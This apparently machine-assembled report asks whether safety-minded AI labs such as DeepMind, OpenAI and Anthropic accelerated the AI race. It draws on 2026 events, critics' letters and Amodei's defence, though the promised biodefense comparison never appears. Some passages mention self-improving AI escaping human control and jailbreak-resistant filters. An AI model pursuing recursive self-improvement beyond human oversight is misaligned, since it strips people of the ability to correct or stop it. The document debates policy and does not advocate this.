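# Does entering a dangerous field to make it safer speed up the danger? AI labs, biodefense laboratories and earlier weapons programmes

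## The AI labs founded to contain a danger

People who feared advanced artificial intelligence founded several of the companies that now build the most capable AI systems. They expected somebody to build such systems regardless of what they did, and thought the outcome would be better if careful people were among the builders. Critics think each new company gave the others a reason to hurry, and so brought the danger closer.

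Anthropic is the clearest case. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, mainly, they say, because they thought OpenAI took the risks too lightly. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI. On the day of the share sale, more than 100 protesters gathered outside the company's San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research needed to build more capable ones. One of the speakers, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from Anthropic in September over safety. The founders and the protesters agree that the technology could end in catastrophe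 but disagree about whether people who believe that should be building it.

In this report, safety-motivated entry means starting or joining a risky activity mainly to reduce its risk. Whether it works depends on what would have happened if the entrant had stayed out. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the company on this basis in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he writes that a company run on Anthropic's principles could leave the overall risk from AI lower than if the company did not exist. Comparing AI risk in 2020 and 2026 can't show whether he is right, because computers got cheaper and other firms kept working in the meantime. If the seven founders had not started Anthropic, they might also have stayed at OpenAI and made it faster, more careful, or both.

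A race is a contest in which each party speeds up, or takes less care, because it fears others will get there first. Two companies can compete for customers for years without racing in this sense. According to the Reuters account in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, OpenAI hurried the release of ChatGPT in 2022 because of rumours about an Anthropic chatbot, which would be closer to a race.

### Four meanings of "speeding up the danger"

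Speeding up the danger most plainly means that dangerous capability arrives sooner. Amodei writes that a leading company can do more to improve its rivals' safety practices, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field."

Developers may also take less care, testing for shorter periods or releasing systems they would otherwise have held back. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told Axios (2025) that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep the technology safe. More parties may take part, and each additional company able to build a dangerous system could have an accident, cut a corner or lose its model to thieves. Agreement to slow down may also become harder to reach. Hassabis said in the same interview that rules for AI work only if most nations accept them, which he thought was becoming less likely. He was speaking during a Paris summit at which the United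 States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement.

These effects can vary independently. A new company could bring powerful AI forward by a year and still persuade its rivals to test more thoroughly. It could also add another party that would have to sign any treaty, without changing when powerful AI arrives. Showing that a new company sped up the technology therefore doesn't establish that it raised total risk, and the concern about timing remains even if safety testing improved.

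### DeepMind, 2010

Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do practically any cognitive task a person can. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and a video-game designer before he turned to neuroscience. In a Stanford conversation reported by McDowell (2026), he recalled pitching investors a two-step plan to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. The plan reflected a scientist's ambition and did not include safety.

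More of the fear came from Legg, who in a written interview in 2011 named AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. He put the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that nobody had a good estimate. He also gave a reason for building AI before the safety problem was solved. Researchers could not yet say what intelligence was or how a human-level system would work, he argued, so abstract analysis would be shaky. He also warned that an arms race might follow if large companies or governments began to panic in secret. Legg kept raising the subject with job applicants. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, told TIME that her conversations with him left her worried about her children's future.

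Hassabis hoped AI could be developed safely by a single team, without a race. In a passage from *The Infinity Machine* quoted in a book review on the forum LessWrong, his biographer, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, describes him imagining a group of elite scientists building a safe superintelligence together in a secluded research centre. The model was the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*, Mallaby recalled Hassabis pointing out that the physicist Leo Szilard had conceived the nuclear chain reaction at a crossing near DeepMind's first office, and saying "we are the new Manhattan Project".

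The single team needed a lot of money. Mallaby says that the investor Peter Thiel put in about $2 million for half the company, and that his partners later declined to continue. Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google at the start of 2014 for £400 million, then about $658 million. He obtained a pledge that nobody would use DeepMind's AI for military purposes, but TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* notes that the pledge no longer holds.

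DeepMind only partly fits the definition of safety-motivated entry. Legg's worry was sincere and early, and Hassabis told Fortune (2026) that getting AGI "safely over the line for humanity" matters far more than the commercial race. But the wish to make discoveries came first, and by itself would probably have been enough reason to enter the field.

### OpenAI, 2015

Hassabis alarmed Elon Musk, among others. According to Mallaby, Musk described his plan to settle Mars as insurance against disaster on Earth, and Hassabis replied that an AI could build its own rocket and follow him there. Musk tried to buy DeepMind, but Hassabis turned him down because Musk lacked the computing power the work required.

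Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, was frightened as well. On his blog in 2015 he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and asked governments to regulate it. He thanked Dario Amodei, among others, for reading drafts. On 25 May of that year Altman sent Musk a private email, which became public years later when Musk sued him. He wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was almost definitely no. If it was going to happen anyway, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first." He proposed that Y Combinator start a Manhattan Project for AI.

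A month later Altman set out the plan in more detail. The organisation would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology, and five people would decide how to use it for the good of the world when that was unclear. In a November 2015 message, which OpenAI itself has published, Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity".

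OpenAI's founding announcement of 11 December (OpenAI, 2015) was milder than the private emails. It presented OpenAI as a non-profit with no need to earn a return and $1 billion committed by Musk, Altman, Thiel and other backers. The founders wrote that human-level AI could do society immense good or immense damage, and that when it came within reach, the world would need a leading research institution able to put a good outcome for all above its own interest. Their argument did not mention Google. The emails are better evidence of motive because Altman and Musk were persuading each other and had no audience to please. However, the people who released them were fighting a lawsuit and redacted some passages.

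OpenAI's founding looked like a betrayal to people at DeepMind. Musk and Reid Hoffman, another of OpenAI's donors, had attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board and listened to its plans. According to Mallaby's book, Hassabis felt that they had used what they heard to double-cross him. Mallaby writes that for people who had hoped for a single careful project, OpenAI's founding was like the Fall in the Garden of Eden.

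OpenAI sought to counter concentrated power by spreading the technology widely. *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, raised an early objection through a parable in which well-meaning people end the monopoly on atomic weapons by mailing every household instructions for making one. A correspondent sent the essay to Musk within weeks. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer. He wrote that the name meant everyone should share the benefits and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", though openness helped with recruitment in the meantime.

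The emails are full of rivalry with DeepMind from the first week. On the day of the announcement, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits, and the next day the founders raised everyone's salary by $100,000. In February 2016, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

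By September 2017 the founders also distrusted one another. Sutskever and Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, told Musk that OpenAI existed to avoid "an AGI dictatorship". They shared his fear that Hassabis might create one, but wrote that Musk could do the same with the control he was demanding over a planned for-profit company. They asked Altman whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals. They also admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their own decisions. Musk stopped the talks that afternoon and left the board in February 2018.

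### Anthropic, 2021

Amodei had declined to join OpenAI's founding team in 2015 but joined the lab the following year. He became its research director and led work on the early large language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. In his November 2026 essay, he describes "whether to work in the field at all" as a haunting question. He came to think that the size of the risk depended on how developers trained, tested and restrained their systems. A careful company, he reasoned, could make its own models safer and lead rivals to copy its safety practices, a process he calls a race to the top. He insists that the idea was never to rush to build safe AI before others built unsafe AI.

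Several former employees told Nolan that the founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders were not taking safety seriously enough and were not trustworthy enough to control such a powerful technology. Some added that personal conflict between Amodei and Altman played a part.

The Wall Street Journal reporters Keach Hagey and Berber Jin, in an account republished by To Vima, cover that conflict at much greater length. In 2017 Brockman raised the idea of selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council. Amodei thought this was close to treason and considered quitting. The following year he agreed to stay on condition that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. He then learned that Altman had told the two men they could fire Altman if he did a bad job. These disputes are about trust, and they matter for safety if one believes the company might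 one day control something like AGI.

Other disagreements were ordinary office quarrels. Amodei and his sister Daniela kept Brockman off the language-model project. Amodei resented hearing late that Brockman and Altman were to meet Barack Obama, and felt he got too little credit for OpenAI's charter. When Altman came to his house at the end of 2020 to ask him to stay, Amodei said he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman. In his last weeks at OpenAI, he wrote a memo that contrasted "market" companies, which try to improve the world by selling useful products, with "public-good" companies, which do safety research and address the dangers of AGI. He wrote that the ideal was 75% public good and 25% market.

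Outsiders can't easily weigh these reasons against each other. Amodei wrote his essay six years after the events, in the month his company went public. Hagey and Jin relied on people at two companies that were by then openly hostile to each other. The memo is the best sign that the disagreement over purpose was real at the time, because Amodei wrote it before he had his own company to promote. But it doesn't show that he would have left over purpose alone.

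### xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Musk founded xAI in 2023, the same year he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He believed that OpenAI, which he had helped fund, had become closed and profit-seeking. He said that an AI that cared above all about understanding the universe would be safe because it would find humans interesting and so have reason to keep them around.

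Sutskever followed in 2024 by co-founding Safe Superintelligence. As a member of OpenAI's board, he had voted to remove Altman in November 2023, but Altman had returned within days. The new company promised to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, so that commercial pressure could not rush the work. Sutskever and his co-founders also said they would advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. Their announcement reads like a list of things Sutskever wanted to do differently from OpenAI, though it did not criticise the company.

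Mallaby said at the Council on Foreign Relations that "every single one of the early AI labs" began with people saying they must not destroy humanity. From OpenAI onward, the founders were usually also reacting to a particular predecessor. Musk and Altman distrusted Google and DeepMind, the Amodeis distrusted Altman, and Musk came to distrust OpenAI, which he had helped to start. Without DeepMind, Musk might never have backed a rival to it, and without OpenAI, Anthropic would not have existed in the form it took. Judging the effects of the earliest labs, such as DeepMind, therefore requires deciding how many of their successors to count.

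### Where the companies stand in late 2026

All of these companies except Safe Superintelligence are now among the largest businesses in the world or part of one. Anthropic's shares were offered at $83 and closed their first day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). That valued the company at about $1.76 trillion, though Nolan reports that the figure had fallen closer to $1 trillion by the end of the month. Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees. OpenAI filed confidentially for its own listing in June, a week after Anthropic announced its filing, and Reuters reported that it was seeking a valuation of around $1 trillion. DeepMind merged with Google's other main AI group in 2023 and builds Google's leading models. Musk has made xAI part of SpaceX, which raised $75 billion when it went public in June. In 2026, Mallaby called the models of Google, OpenAI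 and Anthropic "super close" and expected their order to change within three months.

Biodefense laboratories and weapons programmes are useful comparisons because their founders often faced the same choice, between leaving a dangerous field to others and entering it for fear of what they might do. Many also ran for decades and left accident reports, budgets and opened archives, so historians can sometimes check what the feared rival was doing, which nobody can yet do with confidence for AI.

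## The case that these labs sped up the race

Several of the people who accuse the safety-minded labs of speeding up AI used to work for them. Most of these critics accept that the founders were sincerely afraid of the technology. Their complaint is that frightened people with talent and money built it sooner than anyone else would have. Assembled from their writings, the argument has five premises:

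1. Until about 2022, few people outside these labs were willing to spend heavily on general AI, so without the labs it would have arrived later.
2. The labs' results, products and recruiting led richer companies to spend more and release sooner.
3. Making advanced AI safe takes years of research, so faster progress means that less of that research is ready when dangerous systems arrive.
4. The labs' own safety work, and their influence on rivals, have not made up for the lost time.
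5. A company that believes it is the safest builder will keep finding reasons not to slow down.

The critics conclude that the danger came sooner and is greater than it would have been if these people had stayed out. The premise about slowing down matters most for the future. If it is true, a promise to stop once AI becomes really dangerous gives little assurance, because that is when a company will feel most strongly that it can't let others go first.

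### Results that others could copy

Much of the critics' evidence dates from Dario Amodei's years at OpenAI. In her book on the company, the journalist Karen Hao traces his work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 partly to a safety project. In 2017 one of Amodei's teams began training AI on human feedback, a method in which people compare two of a system's attempts and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. The team used it to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip. Amodei then wanted to try the method on a system that could discuss human values, which required a much better language model.

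Amodei's researchers found that a model's performance improved predictably with more data, computing power and parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. They called these regularities scaling laws. Hao writes that Amodei wanted OpenAI to enlarge its model as fast as possible but delay its release, so that his team could use the lead to make the model safe. Some colleagues argued for smaller steps. Amodei wanted to use all ten thousand chips of a supercomputer that Microsoft was about to deliver, when most researchers considered a few dozen chips a lot. The result, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any comparable earlier model.

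The plan depended on secrecy and delay, but there was little of either. In January 2020 four of Anthropic's future founders published the scaling laws. In June OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside customers, which Amodei had not intended. Some critics call him and his circle "moderate accelerationists" largely because of this record. They argue that people who wanted gradual progress should not have published research showing how to speed it up.

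The demonstrations also brought in money. Bill Gates was the last holdout among the people at Microsoft considering investing in OpenAI. In April 2019 a few OpenAI researchers flew to Seattle to show him an enlarged GPT-2, and this persuaded him just enough for Microsoft to invest $1 billion. OpenAI spent most of that on Microsoft's computers.

Rivals were slow to follow. By Hao's account, DeepMind put more resources into language models because of GPT-3. But when Jeff Dean, who ran Google's research division, urged his staff to pool their computing power for one giant model, Google's leaders did not take up the idea. Meta's leaders turned down a similar request from their researchers, and large Chinese companies treated such models as a novelty. All of them started spending heavily only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

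GPT-3 did not set off a general race in 2020, which counts against the simplest version of the critics' argument. But the delay also supports their case, because Google and Meta could study GPT-3 for two years and still held back, so they seem unlikely to have built something like it on their own much before then. Hao concludes that only OpenAI had the backers, the ideology and the fundraiser to bet so much on scale. Critics guess that this bet brought the race forward by anywhere from six months to several years.

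### One more competitor

When Amodei's group left OpenAI, the scaling laws gave them a reason to hurry. Each new generation of models would cost more to train than the last, and one person who left with Amodei told Hao that anyone who wanted to start a company was "on a clock".

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. If rumours of that unreleased chatbot led OpenAI to release ChatGPT sooner, Anthropic helped set off the spending boom without selling a product. Holding a product back doesn't slow a rival who knows it exists. It is unclear how much the rumours sped up ChatGPT's release, and OpenAI also had commercial reasons to release it.

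The restraint did not last long. In a pitch to investors that leaked in April 2023, Anthropic said it planned to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best then available. That July it released a model that could take in about 75,000 words at once, roughly three times as much as ChatGPT. In October 2024 it became the first large lab to release an agent that operated a computer by itself. Even harsh critics concede that none of these was a major advance on the state of the art.

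Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic that same month to work on training models to use computers, later led a research infrastructure team, and left in the summer of 2026. That November, he wrote in an open letter, *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, that Anthropic had "significantly accelerated the AI race" (Zarkesh, 2026). He argues that Anthropic has advanced the most capable models itself and put pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement, and that Chinese companies have gained through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. He gives no figures for these claims. His letter is better evidence of how people at Anthropic thought than of what its competitors would have done without Anthropic.

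### Recruits with a mission

Zarkesh joined Anthropic largely because he believed in its founding premise, and he thinks the company selects for altruists. That lets it recruit people whom a higher salary elsewhere might not have tempted.

Whether such hiring speeds up AI depends on what the recruits would otherwise have done. Anthropic adds a capable person to the effort to build AI when it hires someone who would have studied AI safety at a university or worked in government, but not when it hires an engineer who would have gone to Google. Critics point out that 80,000 Hours, a careers service used by many people worried about AI, has long listed jobs at Anthropic. They add that people who join to work on safety can end up improving the product.

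Members of the AI safety movement have argued online about how much of the decisive work their own side did. One argued that the movement did a fairly small part of all the research that made AI more capable, but a much larger part of the research by people who took AGI seriously. Hardly anyone else took it seriously at the time, which is how the movement came to help create the labs. He thought that persuading one more person to worry about AGI would now speed up AI development far less, because the idea was already "in the water supply".

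His opponent thought this understated the movement's responsibility. He replied that OpenAI and Anthropic account for a huge proportion of the past decade's progress, and that starting a lab should itself count as making AI more capable. He also doubted that the field had really caught up. In his view, many researchers talk about AGI now because it has become respectable, and they rarely work out for themselves what comes next. He thought people at Anthropic took recursive self-improvement more seriously than people at DeepMind and OpenAI, and that this helped the company catch up from far behind.

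They broadly agreed about the past, and both belonged to the movement they were blaming. They disagreed about the present, which matters to anyone deciding whether to join a lab today. If the first man is right, someone who joins in 2026 does much less harm than someone who joined in 2016, even if the critics are right about the history.

### Money and approval from worried funders

Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave OpenAI $30 million in OpenAI's early years. In return, it got a seat on OpenAI's board for a few years. Holden Karnofsky, who led the foundation, shared a house with Dario and Daniela Amodei at the time and later married Daniela.

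The grant was small beside the $1 billion that OpenAI's first backers had promised, or the $1 billion that Microsoft later invested. But critics say it helped keep OpenAI going after Elon Musk left. They also think it made OpenAI look like a respectable place to work to safety researchers who had doubts. Even one defender of the grant saw this endorsement as its main possible harm, because the people who then went to work at OpenAI mattered far more than the money.

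Karnofsky defended the grant in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He accepted that, other things being equal, faster progress is bad because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had also set good precedents, and that the company likely to exist in its place would have cared less about the risks. He called the claim that OpenAI had done net harm "highly debatable". He also said the grant was largely meant to give the foundation a part in OpenAI's early decisions rather than to help the company grow. He did not count the grant among the foundation's worse ones.

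His defence depends on what the board seat achieved. One supporter of the grant thought it had worked when OpenAI promised in 2023 to use 20% of its computing power to make AI safe. A sceptic replied that the promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had then. The computing power used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year, so by 2027 the promised amount would be a tiny share of the total. Influence over the board also turned out to matter much less than its defenders had hoped, since the board removed Altman later that year but he returned within days.

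Anthropic also began with money from people who feared AI. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested in its first round, and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX bought $500 million of non-voting shares about a year later. Tallinn says he often has to explain why he invests in a technology he fears. He thinks AI would have come almost as fast without his money, but he calls criticism of such investments fair under functional decision theory, which holds that people should choose as if they were also choosing for everyone who reasons as they do. Although one worried investor changes little, a dozen who invest because they each believe this can together fund a company.

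Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk, declined a chance to invest in Anthropic, partly because he did not want to signal approval. Tallinn says the same concern made him hesitate.

### How staying ahead became a duty

Zarkesh's letter is mostly about how good intentions can become a reason to race. He believes Anthropic's founders were sincere and that Amodei is "driven by an immense care for the world". But if Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, he writes, there is an altruistic case for keeping it in front. Compromises on safety then become easier to justify, since falling behind would let someone worse shape the future. He was gradually disturbed by how strong the reasons had to be before the company would risk its lead.

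He thinks this explains how Anthropic's strategy changed. At first its leaders were unsure whether to do research on more capable models. Then they said the company would stay near the frontier without pushing it forward. Eventually they came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. The company's public statements fit the middle of this account fairly well. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in 2023, it said it might prefer the transition to take centuries, but had to prepare for "the outcomes we anticipate and not the ones we hope for." In 2026 it revised its responsible scaling policy, the published rules that link a model's dangerous abilities to the safeguards it must have. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company now argues that pausing while others carry on could make the world less safe.

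Zarkesh argues that Anthropic's case for pushing ahead depends on not trusting anybody else to lead. The better its staff think of OpenAI, the weaker that case becomes, so the company has an incentive to maintain a low opinion of Altman. Individuals feel the same pressure. Zarkesh had been proud of his work and found it "deeply unsettling" to consider that it might have made the world worse. He realised only when he left how far he had been reasoning towards a comfortable answer.

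This matters in practice because the labs are now discussing whether to slow down together. OpenAI recently published figures on how well its models predict text. Labs normally guard these figures closely because they reveal how fast training is improving. Zarkesh calls their publication "a true olive branch". He admits that OpenAI may favour a slowdown based on those figures out of self-interest. But every possible scheme has flaws, and he worries that Anthropic's staff will be unable to tell their honest objections from their wish to stay ahead. He also thinks Anthropic's hawkish view of China has made international agreement harder.

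Zarkesh also praises Anthropic's safety research and its work on regulation, and says it has made real sacrifices by delaying its next large training run and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. This praise makes his criticism more believable, but the sacrifices he describes count against the idea that the company will never make any.

Anthropic could have a motive to distrust OpenAI and still be right to distrust it. Its founders had worked for Altman and had specific complaints about him. The argument from motive also applies to people who quit Anthropic, since they have a reason to believe that the job they gave up was harmful.

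In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, another critic, CA23 (2026), infers from Anthropic's behaviour that the company intends to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead for safety research. After that, it would let AI improve itself very quickly and try to use the resulting AI to end the danger permanently. CA23 expects the lead to be less than a month. If so, Anthropic would have sped up the whole field to gain a few extra weeks of safety research. But a lead could still be useful in other ways, and CA23 grants that commercial success has helped the company influence policy.

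### Racing and hypocrisy

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, his main complaint was that AI companies were racing. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026) quotes him as saying that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". At Anthropic, he wrote, people understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. According to The Pioneer's *AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026), he called this a "hubristic gamble" and thought a private company's employees had no right to launch it on their internal messaging system. He wanted the big American labs to agree on ways to slow down.

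Two senior researchers who stayed at Anthropic backed parts of what he said. Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. His post matters here because he describes much the same reasoning as Coxon and Zarkesh but had no resignation to justify. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe.

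Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. He makes a different complaint about Anthropic, one that could be true even if the company had not sped up the development of powerful AI at all. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares (2026) says he is not confident whether it is right to build a technology that threatens everyone's life if you think you can do it more safely than others. But he is sure that anyone who does so must also do everything possible to "change the circumstances" that seem to make it necessary. He thinks Anthropic's leaders don't behave as if they believed their own warnings. When the broadcaster Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans, Amodei, by Soares's account, began talking about Coxon instead and then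 said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high".

*The MisAnthropic Statement*, published the day before Anthropic sold its shares, makes both kinds of complaint. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organised it, and more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The signatories write that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They also accuse it of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. The Center adds that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as one of its main advantages, according to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026).

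Soares signed the statement, and so did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible and so is unlikely to object to Anthropic for speeding it up. The signatories say that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but they single Anthropic out because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". This varied group shares a distrust of a company that, in the words of the Center's director Dan Hendrycks, "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". The long list of eminent signatories is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic sped up AI.

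A lab can also speed up the race without being hypocritical. OpenAI's early researchers may have meant what they said about safety and still hurried the field along by years. Broken promises matter to the question of speed mainly because a company that drops a pledge when it becomes expensive is less likely to keep a later one to slow down.

### Which premises can be tested

Several of the critics' premises are claims of fact:

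- Rivals spent more, or released sooner, because of what these labs did. Dated memos, budgets and release decisions would show this, and lawsuits have already brought some of OpenAI's into the open.
- Others would not have built large language models soon anyway. Nobody can rerun history, but researchers can find out what Google, Meta and the Chinese companies had planned and paid for before ChatGPT.
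- Safety-minded people did a large share of the decisive work. Author lists and employment histories give a rough measure, although they can't show who would have taken their places.
- The labs' safety practices did not spread far enough to make up for the lost time. Researchers can check which rivals adopted which practices, and when.
- Companies that think themselves safest will not slow down. Comparing old pledges with later conduct gives some evidence, and a stronger test would be an agreement that cost Anthropic its lead.

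Facts alone can't settle how much lost time a more careful builder would justify. Someone who thinks five more years would have let researchers solve the safety problem will judge the labs harshly, even if every other developer adopted their practices. Given the same record, people will judge the labs much more kindly if they think researchers could have learned little in those years without powerful models to study.

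## The case that careful entrants make AI safer

Dario Amodei's defence of Anthropic starts from the claim that the odds of an AI disaster are not fixed in advance. In his November 2026 essay, he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice". He thinks good choices by developers could make the risks very small, though never zero.

If he is right, who builds AI matters a great deal. A careful company makes its own models safer, but that helps only in proportion to its share of the field. The race to the top is meant to make the other models safer too, by changing how everyone else builds them.

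### How one company could change the others

The simplest way is to publish techniques that rivals can use. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, explained this idea in a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. Most safety measures have drawbacks, such as using more computing power, taking time or trying users' patience. Rivals will ignore measures with large drawbacks, so he wants Anthropic to find ones with drawbacks so small that a competitor has little reason to refuse them. One example is constitutional classifiers, filters that make it much harder to trick a model into giving dangerous help.

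Karnofsky compares this with a campaign, funded by Open Philanthropy, that asked grocers and fast-food chains to promise to use only eggs from cage-free hens. Many agreed quickly, sometimes after ten protesters turned up, and he estimates later compliance at perhaps half or more. He thinks the campaign worked because the change was cheap for the companies and still helped the hens. But the campaigners won those promises without entering the egg business, so the example supports outside pressure at least as well as it supports starting a company. The case for entering AI also depends on the claim that researchers can't invent comparable safety measures, or show that they work, without a leading model of their own. Karnofsky says only that a company with the most powerful or most popular models is in a much better position to do so.

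Competition for staff is the mechanism Amodei describes in most detail. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of them drawn by a responsible practice he calls X. When they accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of X. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become much more interested in X once a few candidates have said this. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand because nobody has to order the change, which he says is why people underestimate it.

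He doesn't say what X was or which companies changed, and he is describing his own success. The mechanism is still plausible, because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. It also complicates the critics' complaint about recruitment, because although the altruists Anthropic drew into the industry may have sped it up, rivals that want to hire them have to take their concerns seriously.

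Customers are a weaker source of pressure for safety. Amodei says a similar effect occurs only "sometimes" with customers or the media, and some evidence suggests that customers can push against safety. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that Amodei said in October that Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons were strict enough for biologists to joke about, and that rivals sometimes used this to win business. Karnofsky says many business customers insist that AI companies delete every record of their conversations. If a model then caused a serious accident, investigators might never learn that AI was involved.

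A careful company can also advise lawmakers and show them that a rule is practical by following it first. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that AI companies admit embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and he notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, later recommended similar steps for the whole industry. His November essay proposes a law that would require such evaluators, risk assessments, testing and audits, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a way to govern the pace of the whole field. In Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), one of the company's five measures of success is that AI safety becomes "a universal practice backstopped by law". Karnofsky likewise sees no way to reach a truly low level of risk without government, since only common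 rules could end the race.

Anthropic's record with lawmakers is mixed. Amodei says the company played a key role in passing SB 53, a Californian AI safety law, and argued for a stronger version when regulation was unpopular. Lansing (2026) points out in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* that Anthropic had publicly opposed SB 1047, an earlier and much stronger Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

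Finally, a company with a powerful model can learn what it does before others have one, and can give it to defenders first. Anthropic had its Mythos models in February 2026, but until June it gave access only to a small group of partners working on computer security. The company reports that defenders have used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software. This benefit doesn't depend on persuading any competitor, but it lasts only until attackers get an equally good model.

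### Why the defenders accept some extra speed

Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, and he doesn't claim to have handled this perfectly. In a footnote, he says the race to the top still works for a company that isn't leading, but less powerfully. Both the benefit and the harm therefore grow as a company gets closer to the lead.

He accepts the trade partly because he thinks stopping is neither possible nor desirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, expects enormous benefits from the technology, and believes people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which Lansing quotes, calls the company "a calculated bet" that applies "if powerful AI is coming regardless". The bet therefore depends on the replacement argument, that others would build the technology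 anyway.

Anthropic's staff had other reasons for thinking the company would speed up AI development only slightly. *My understanding of Anthropic strategy*, an early account by someone deciding whether to work there, records the view that OpenAI already meant to go as fast as it could, so a new competitor would not make it hurry. Anthropic might also draw away investors and customers who would otherwise have paid for OpenAI's work. The same account admits that a new company could also excite investors about AI in general. The story that rumours of Claude hurried the release of ChatGPT conflicts with the staff's view, because it implies that OpenAI was not already going as fast as it could.

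The newest part of Amodei's case is that a leading company can choose to slow down when it matters most. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what people intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls this delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be about half of a three-month lead. He also says that no accident forced the delay. But one company's delay slows the field only if the others don't use the time to overtake it.

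### Do the other companies want to slow down?

Critics often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would prefer that all go slowly, but each goes fast for fear that the others will. If so, a company that joins the race is part of the problem, even if it races only because others do. Karnofsky accepts the moral reasoning but says it doesn't fit AI, because too many of the people building AI "don't want to slow down". They don't believe in the risks or don't mind them, he says, and some might happily accept a 10% chance of destroying the world for a 10% chance of owning the most successful business in history. He thinks they would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out, since they would have a better chance of winning and of hiring people who want to win. In his view, racing against such rivals no more betrays them than fighting tigers in the wilderness betrays the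 tigers.

Karnofsky also answers Jaan Tallinn's worry about choosing for everyone who reasons alike, because he thinks the group who would follow his reasoning is too small to matter. When his interviewer pressed him, he said that if everyone who shares his fears left AI companies and capabilities work altogether, he would expect "a slight slowing down, but not a large" one, because others would quickly take over the money and much of the talent. He says the world would probably pause if everyone thought as he did, and he would welcome slower progress by itself. But he thinks losing careful people would do more harm than the delay would do good.

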